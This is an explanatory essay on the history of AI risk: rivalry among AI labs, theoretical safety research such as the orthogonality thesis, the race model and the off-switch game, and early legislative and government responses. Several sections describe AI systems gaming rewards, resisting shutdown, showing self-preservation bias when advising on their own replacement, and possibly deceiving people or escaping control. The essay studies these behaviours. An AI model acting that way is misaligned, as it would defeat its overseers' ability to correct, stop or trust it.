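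Yudkowsky had given another reason to care who builds AGI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" at the last moment with results that would make its AI safe. If outsiders' advice comes too late, safety researchers need to be inside the project from the beginning. Yudkowsky reached a different conclusion than the companies' founders did, and his institute now wants development to stop.

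### Did the people who warned about AI start the race?

Altman made the best-known version of this charge in February 2023, partly as praise. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The claim about DeepMind agrees with Mallaby's history, but the one about OpenAI is harder to confirm. Yudkowsky's writing had shaped the debate that Altman joined, though the reason Altman gave Musk in 2015 for starting OpenAI was concern about Google.

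Yudkowsky blames OpenAI's founders for harming humanity's chances of survival. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage done by OpenAI's launch. He thought the launch had destroyed a new spirit of cooperation and turned the question into one of who would own the machine. Musk and DeepMind's founders had met at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico only 11 months before the launch. By launch day Altman was telling Musk that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

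The usual reply is that capable AI was coming anyway. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto made deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither advance depended on SIAI. If Sutskever was right that hardware determined the pace of progress, Google and Facebook would eventually have used the same hardware.

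This reply works better against the claim that the founders made AGI possible than against the claim that they made it arrive sooner. *The Infinity Machine*, as summarised in the LessWrong review, describes a case of them speeding it up. According to the book, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." If the account is right, Anthropic sped up OpenAI even while holding back its own model, because OpenAI's fear of being overtaken was enough to make it act.

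Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the charge and the reply:

- DeepMind's early correspondence with investors would show whether anyone else was willing to fund it in 2010.
- Google's and Facebook's budgets for large models, before and after December 2015 and November 2022, would show whether they were already growing as fast or jumped in response to a competitor.
- Release plans from the same companies would show which products they brought forward, and which safety tests they shortened to do it.
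- A record of which safety methods began at the newer companies and spread to their rivals would help to measure the benefit, p − q, that the founders hoped for.

Most of these records are private. Those released through Musk's lawsuit show rivalry over staff and computers from OpenAI's first day, which supports the charge that the founders intensified the competition. The records cannot show when AGI research would have reached the same point without the founders.

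### What became of the founding safeguards

DeepMind lost much of its independence. In 2021 Google ended talks about giving it more autonomy, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons. The pledge had been similar to one of the conditions that Hassabis described.

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman. The directors who voted to fire him included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley. Most of the staff threatened to leave, which would have left the board without a working company. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

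In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. If Musk had won his lawsuit, OpenAI could have been forced to return to the nonprofit structure, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*. By the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

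Anthropic tried to protect its aims by limiting what investors can decide. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects most of the directors. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public in October, and public shareholders will have almost no control. This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but it leaves much of the power with the founders.

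On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In 2015 Altman had believed that nobody could stop AI, so it was best to build it before Google did. The new proposal assumes that rivals can agree to slow down, and it cannot work without Google's consent.

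## How did the research programmes differ?

The early organisations agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagreed about what researchers could usefully study before it existed. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied what a superintelligence would try to do and how its builders would compete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a mathematical account of how a mind could be made reliable. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley worked on designing machines to account for uncertainty about what people want. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities proposed studying accidents in ordinary machine learning systems, and most research on AI safety now follows their approach.

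| Programme | The problem as its researchers saw it | Main products | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Nobody knows what a superintelligence would aim for, or how rivals would behave in a race to build one | Two theses about goals, surveys of experts, a model of an AI race | Philosophers still dispute the theses; FHI closed in 2024 |
| MIRI | People's concepts are too confused to describe a safe superintelligence | Work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and corrigibility | MIRI lost confidence in its newest research in 2020 |
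| Berkeley | Machines pursue fixed objectives that people cannot write down correctly | Assistance games | Researchers still use such games to study shutdown |
| Machine learning | Trained systems do things their designers never intended | Experiments on existing systems | Now the dominant approach |

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom stated FHI's two best-known claims about AI in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. Like Yudkowsky before him, he reasoned that a planner can use this skill for any goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach.

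Bostrom gave several answers to the usual objection that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and do it. The simplest comes from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that nobody acts on a belief without also having a desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or become very clever without forming any. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan well.

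The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom noted that it does not show how easily engineers could give a machine a goal of their choice, though he expected a goal such as calculating the digits of pi to be easier to build than human values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis as a guide to real machines, and calls stories like the one about the paperclip machine "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Companies now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, so a model learns about human values. A clever machine is therefore less likely to misunderstand people. This training is weaker evidence against a machine that understands people but has different goals, which is what worried Bostrom.

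### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, builds on Stephen Omohundro's argument about self-improving AI. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same few intermediate goals useful, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom discussed five:

- Survival: an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal.
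- Stable goals: an agent that acquires new final goals will stop working for its present ones.
- Intelligence and information: both lead to better decisions.
- Technology: better tools get more out of the same materials.
- Resources: matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

He allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, or rely on expert advice instead of becoming smarter. It might also decide that expanding isn't worth the effort because rivals already hold the resources. But a modest goal alone doesn't prevent expansion. A machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips could use ever more resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with its other goals.

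Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the thesis in 2021, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents similar results. Suppose, for example, that an agent can end up in one of three states, off, A or B, and can reach A or B only by staying on. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Off has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better for two thirds of the possible goals. If nine states require staying on, the share rises to nine tenths.

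Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such results fall well short of predicting catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, power could be useful to a machine that would never seize it. The argument for catastrophe holds only if many agents want so much power that humanity permanently loses its own.

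Thorstad also objects to counting possible goals, because real machines get their goals from training. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour one of these crimes. The number of possible crimes does not make the person more likely to commit one. In another example, designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's reasoning, most goals would then lead the agent into Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

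These objections seriously undermine the theorems as forecasts. Thorstad's evidence about existing models is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can deny wanting to survive and still act to preserve themselves, so the paper tests their choices. A model advises on whether to replace an AI system, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. If it recommends keeping the current system only when it plays that system, its role has changed its answer. The bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2%. The test does not show whether a biased model is reasoning about its goals or imitating people who defend their jobs.

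In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly vindicates Bostrom's thesis that power is a convergent goal, meaning that it is useful for many different final goals. He shows that this holds in a precise sense for agents that maximise expected utility. He also proves that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals, which limits what the thesis can predict. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so it is most useful for the superintelligence without serious rivals that FHI had in mind, and less useful for ordinary AI systems.

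### What the experts expected

FHI also tried to predict when such machines might arrive. In a 1997 paper, before FHI existed, Bostrom had estimated that computers would have enough power for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024. Such estimates depend on guesses about the brain's computing power and can be wrong if better algorithms reduce the power required.

FHI instead asked AI researchers what they expected, and Sandberg credits it with pioneering systematic surveys of them. In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave more than a trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. In follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023, experts expected human-level AI sooner. Sandberg's main conclusion was that the experts agreed on little and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts. The surveys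 are better evidence of researchers' attitudes than of what will happen. Most members of the 2009 AAAI panel had doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but by 2017 researchers who took the possibility seriously could point to many colleagues who did too.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competing teams would give up in order to be first. MIRI's *New Paper* adds that Carl Shulman contributed to the work while he was a research fellow there. The model has these parts:

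- There are n teams, and each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

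Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety once the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

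If μ/(e × n) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). That chance rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e), and falls as skill plays a greater role (μ).

The most surprising result is about information. For μ = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
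|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be a strong one that had no need to gamble.

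The percentages only illustrate the formulas, since nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies. The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that every team understands the risk correctly. But precautions may help a team win if customers want safe products, and overconfident teams would take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

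Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. In their model, all teams share the same values and differ only in capability. The model therefore leaves out the possibility, which OpenAI's founders later relied on, that one team is more careful than the rest.

### Drexler's objection

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at FHI, objected that much AI safety research assumed a single agent with goals of its own. He argued that people often have little need for such an agent, and that engineers and companies would be more likely to develop what he called comprehensive AI services, many systems that together do everything a superintelligence could do. According to Sandberg, Drexler thought this could bring the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks of agents. Drexler went further than Karnofsky had with tool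 AI in 2012 by describing a whole economy that runs on such systems.

If Drexler is right, Bostrom's theses apply to fewer of the systems that people build, and the race model's assumption that one winner decides the future is wrong. Drexler seems to have been right that useful AI need not begin as an agent, and Sandberg thinks the report anticipated much about the language models that appeared soon afterwards. But developers can turn a language model into an agent, much as Tallinn had said of tools in 2011. Companies have good reason to do this because, as Tarsney points out, such agents could do work that companies now pay people for.

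### Why MIRI wanted new mathematics

MIRI continued to focus on the single agent. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) started from Omohundro's argument about resources. It called for reliable designs that tolerate errors, and for ways to teach a machine what to value. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, explains that MIRI expected theoretical work to make safe systems easier to design later.

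MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gave the fullest defence of starting with theory. It compared AI researchers to people trying to reach the Moon before anyone understands Newton's mechanics or calculus. MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Its results were meant to give engineers a clear view of the problem, not to tell them how to build a safe AI. MIRI also warned that training might produce a capable machine whose aims differ from the ones it was trained for, just as evolution selected human beings for having descendants and produced people who use birth control. The MIRI staff still wanted AGI, and in a footnote executive director Nate Soares wrote that never building it would be a tragedy comparable to extinction by AI.

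The work on decision theory concerned how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. MIRI's researchers studied programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other will cooperate can cooperate with a copy of itself, and a program that always betrays cannot exploit it. This could matter if advanced AIs can inspect one another, though present-day AI systems are far too complicated for such proofs.

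Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees all these consequences at once, so it does not allow for doubt about a distant digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (2016) and a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), treat a probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if a statement is true. If a computer kept pricing "this digit is 7" at 0.30 for successive distant digits, and sevens turned up a tenth of the time, a trader could keep selling those shares forever at an average gain of 0.20 each. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading program can exploit in this way. The main theorem is that a computer can in principle run one.

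The theorem is a theoretical advance, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, and the method is far too slow for practical use. The 2018 update quotes MIRI board member Anna Salamon as saying that logical induction involved "no practical engineering at all". MIRI described the result as a hint about how AI systems might reason.

A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky looked for a way to adjust an agent's goals so that it accepts shutdown and otherwise behaves as before. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this approach could at best make the agent indifferent to being switched off. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent. If being switched off is worth 0, the agent has a reason to disable the switch.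 If its designers raise that value to 150, it has a reason to press the switch itself. At exactly 100 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it would disable the switch if doing so brought even the slightest advantage.

### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI began a new programme alongside its older mathematical work. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps. They hoped to find a method that was equally general but easier to understand and direct. They admitted that it was "not going to sort cat pictures" any time soon. MIRI did not publish the technical details, and its *2018 in Review* (2019) confirms that not publishing was the default for its research overall.

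In November 2018 MIRI wrote that none of its staff expected the new research "to die soon". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and a reduction in the work. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) said that the research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In a statement that MIRI quoted on LessWrong, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work.

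MIRI still published other theoretical work in 2020, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames. But because it had kept the details of the failed programme private, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong or whether a larger team with more time might have succeeded. The secrecy also prevented other researchers from finding errors earlier. In 2023 MIRI adopted influencing governments as one of its main objectives.

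### Berkeley's off-switch game

Russell's group at Berkeley tried to design a machine with an incentive to accept correction. In an assistance game, which the group first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and treats the person's actions as evidence of those preferences. Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal in 2001, that an AI should treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence. Russell's group formulated the idea mathematically, which allowed them to prove results about it.

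Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it to analyse a robot with an off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
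- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who knows the right answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows only the good action.

The robot therefore waits for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good.

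The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 20 = 6 − 14p.

At an error rate of 20% this comes to 3.2, and the robot still waits. Above about 43% it is negative, so the robot switches itself off, which is safe but useless. A robot that is more confident in its action behaves more dangerously:

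| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which it stops waiting | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any errors at all | Acts without permission |

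A machine should sometimes ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is certain and wrong will also ignore a person who is right. Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to choose useful actions. They found that this problem gets worse as the number of available actions grows.

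The simple game also makes the person the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn from other sources, it might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance first fixes the value of the action and only the person learns it. This version makes explicit that the machine's decision depends on its initial beliefs, which its designers have to get right. They also have to build a machine that aims at the person's preferences, which the theorem assumes.

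Researchers are still looking for a better way to design machines that can be safely switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the goal as a machine that people can safely switch off, that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise works well. The paper treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Researchers at MIRI and FHI had looked for much the same combination of properties ten years earlier.

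### Safety as experimental work

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the danger in terms that any machine learning researcher could accept. They wrote about "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend, and their list of five problems did not depend on superintelligence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts their main example, a household cleaning robot, which fits the list as follows:

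- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it covers its camera so that it sees no mess.
- Scalable supervision: its owner is too busy to check most of its work.
- Safe exploration: it tries new ways to mop and puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office and then has to work in a factory.

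Experimenters could look for these problems in small systems straight away. Thorstad describes two cases. An agent that was rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. In 1960, Wiener had imagined machines that do what people ask instead of what they want. Researchers could now produce such behaviour on purpose, measure how often it appeared and test remedies.

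This approach probably became dominant because neural networks turned out to be the way to build powerful AI. MIRI's mathematics described idealised agents and gave engineers no method for changing the systems they were training. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment, and a doctoral student can finish one in a few months. It also helped that Amodei and his co-authors worked in the laboratories and universities where machine learning was advancing. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

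MIRI argued against this approach in 2018, writing that even great progress in making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. Experiments on weaker models cannot settle the disagreement, which is about whether the same methods will work on much stronger ones. But by 2020 MIRI had failed to produce an alternative, so the experimenters had the better record.

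Researchers now test for the dangers that Bostrom and Omohundro described, though the evidence is still thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 recent studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of them, including self-preservation, reward hacking and strategic deception. Studies of whether an AI can copy itself to other computers had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, or knowledge of their own circumstances, but that rating depended on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies.

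The ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of disaster. Several reviewers, including the lead author, work at the Future of Life Institute, so they had little motive to understate the evidence. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. But the review covers only models released up to mid-2025, which they consider a generation behind the best. None of the 19 studies came close to reproducing the conditions in which people use AI, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly do so for the most dangerous abilities.

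## How did AI risk first reach governments?

In a December 2003 law on nanotechnology, the United States Congress told federal officials to consider the development of AI "which exceeds human capacity". The expert committee that should have studied the subject declined to do so.

AI risk researchers began advising governments directly about ten years later. British, American and United Nations officials listened to them, but official reports before 2020 usually treated superintelligence as too distant to need a policy. The researchers influenced research plans and the choice of later government advisers more than they influenced rules.

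### Bill Joy's warning

The 2003 law came out of a public argument that Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started with an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy took his forecasts largely from futurists. He had become alarmed after talking to Ray Kurzweil in 1998, and he also drew on Hans Moravec and K. Eric Drexler. They mostly welcomed the future they described, but Joy thought it might have no place for people.

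Joy was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argued that a robot or an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, may be able to copy itself. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large factories, while the new technologies might require little more than knowledge, so a small group could cause a catastrophe. He concluded that people should give up some lines of research altogether, the policy of "relinquishment" that Yudkowsky rejected in 2001.

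Joy cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology. The treaties are a weak precedent for his proposal because they ban weapons but not most of the underlying science. The Soviet Union also ran a large, secret biological weapons programme after signing the biological weapons treaty.

AI entered the nanotechnology debate partly because futurists already discussed the two together. *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, a workshop paper published by the National Academy of Engineering in 2004, describes how transhumanists and extropians adopted Drexler's vision and often linked it with AI. In November 2002, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of intelligent, self-copying nanorobots, brought Joy's fears to a much larger audience.

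### A congressman asks when machines will surpass people

On 9 April 2003, while Congress was preparing a bill to fund nanotechnology research, the House of Representatives' science committee held a hearing on the technology's effects on society. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), includes a staff briefing that summarised Joy's essay. The staff noted that many experts thought his predictions belonged in science fiction, but credited him with energising the debate.

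Two of the four witnesses, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, came from the futurist world. The others were Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, and Langdon Winner, a political scientist who studied technology. Nobody from SIAI testified. In 2000, Yudkowsky had hoped to keep politicians away from AI altogether.

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, told the witnesses that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", because it had given people nuclear fusion. He asked each of them how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil answered 26 years, which fits his published forecast of 2029 for machines that pass as human. Colvin guessed 45 years and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said "I hope never", and asked why public money should help produce "an eventual race of post-humans". Kurzweil replied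 that the technology would enhance the human species, not replace it.

Peterson said she was surprised that the question had come up in Congress, which is some evidence that the Foresight Institute had not prompted Sherman to raise it. A reporter for The Hill who had interviewed Sherman attributed his questions to warnings by scientists and by writers such as Crichton (*Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?*, 2003). Sherman had also read Kurzweil, whose forecast he quoted at the hearing. Futurist ideas therefore reached the law through a politician who was alarmed by them.

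Colvin wanted Congress to spend its money on a more immediate danger. Tiny particles were already in cosmetics, and scientists knew little about what they do inside the body. She pointed out that most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea of self-copying machines. Peterson answered that in more than 20 years she had found no substantive technical argument against them, and asked for a study of whether they were feasible.

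### How the clause became law

The House Committee on Science voted on the bill on 1 May. Its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists each amendment. Sherman proposed that research on ethical and social concerns should cover "the implications of possible development of non-human intelligence", and members adopted the amendment by voice vote. They also accepted his proposal for a later study of safe nanotechnology, including its use in developing AI.

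They rejected the amendment by Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, to reserve at least 5% of the funds for research on ethical and social questions. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $118 million. *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003), a report from that day, describes a "spirited back-and-forth" over whether Congress should fix an amount.

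The full House debated the bill on 7 May for almost three hours, mostly about its possible effects on society, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Sherman told members that new forms of intelligence might become people's protectors or competitors, or might keep people as pets. According to the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), he did not expect these questions to arise within ten years, but he wanted to act early because he thought working out what to do about them would take longer than that. He had in mind Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which gave the government only six years' notice of the atomic bomb.

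The House and Senate merged their bills in November, and President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. By then the wording had changed from "nonhuman intelligence" to "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", and the same clause mentioned enhancing human intelligence. The United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018) still contained the clause. It requires officials to use research, activities at the new research centres and public discussions to make sure that the nanotechnology programme considers such concerns. Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed safety standards or strategies, and listed AI as one of six subjects for the study.

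The study appeared in 2006 as the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size*. Its committee said in the preface that assessing the need for standards on AI and other "futuristic" subjects would be "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", by which it mainly meant risks to health and the environment.

The committee had a point about standards, because in 2006 nobody could have said what a standard for superhuman AI should require. But Congress had also asked about strategies, and Sherman's argument for an early start did not depend on the danger being close. The Act covered AI only where nanotechnology helped to create it, which made the subject easy to drop. In 2023 the President's science advisers recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the Act because nanotechnology had matured (PCAST 2023). No AI policy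 followed from the reference to superhuman AI that Sherman had put into federal law.

### Advice to Britain and the United Nations

In Britain, AI risk reached the government through philosophers at Oxford. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, devoted his 2014 annual report to innovation and risk. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote a chapter on existential risk for the report's volume of evidence, and their examples included AI and engineered pathogens.

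Beckstead and Ord argued that governments neglect existential risks because protection against them is a global public good. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so if its government pays for a measure that makes human extinction less likely, about 99% of the living people who benefit are foreigners. Future generations also benefit, but they have no vote. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. This argument explains why governments would do too little about a real risk, but it does not show how large the risk from AI is. Their chapter made existential risk a respectable subject for official advice, though it gave the views of two outside experts and did not commit ministers to anything.

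Bostrom and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spoke to diplomats at the United Nations in New York on 14 October 2015. Georgia and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, had organised the meeting, which was mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and produced no resolution. UNICRI later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, but much of the centre's work was about how police forces could use AI. In those years, UN negotiations on AI were mainly about autonomous weapons, which governments could discuss without taking a view on superintelligence.

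### Three official reports

Between 2016 and 2018, official bodies in Washington and London examined AI as a whole, and each had to decide what to do about superintelligence.

| Date | Body | View of superintelligence | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | White House National Science and Technology Council | It should have little effect on current policy | Watch for signs of rapid progress and fund long-term research |
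| October 2016 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | No recommendation on it | A standing commission on AI |
| April 2018 | House of Lords Select Committee on AI | The real risks are more mundane | A code of conduct based on five principles |

The White House asked the public for comments in the summer of 2016, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was among the respondents. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report, described the intelligence explosion fairly, including the possibility that people might lose control or die out. It agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with present problems of security,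 privacy and safety, and to fund some longer-term research.

This reasoning holds for policies that are useful whether or not the danger is real, such as research on making AI systems reliable, but not for policies worth adopting only if it is real. A treaty to prevent a race between countries, for example, could take decades to negotiate and would be hard to justify for the AI of 2016. Sherman had argued that governments should start early on such problems. When to start depends on how long the preparations take compared with how long AI takes to develop, and the council estimated only the second.

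On the same day, the council published a research plan that gave more weight to the long-term problem. It called for research on AI that can rewrite its own software. The topics included ways to confine a system during testing, to check that it still follows its designers' goals, and to let it learn what its users value. These ideas came from the work of MIRI, FHI and Stuart Russell's group. The plan made them legitimate subjects for federal research, which the 2003 Act had not done, but it did not give them a budget.

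The Commons committee also published its report on 12 October 2016. FHI gave evidence to the inquiry, but the committee concentrated on jobs, bias, accountability and the testing of AI systems. The government never set up the commission the committee proposed. Instead, in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked mostly on how organisations use data and algorithms.

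The Lords committee received more than 200 written submissions, including some from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. Its members wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines, but that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Their fifth principle, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", would apply to a superintelligence as well as to a weapon. But they proposed neither a way to enforce it nor research on how to build a machine that would obey it.

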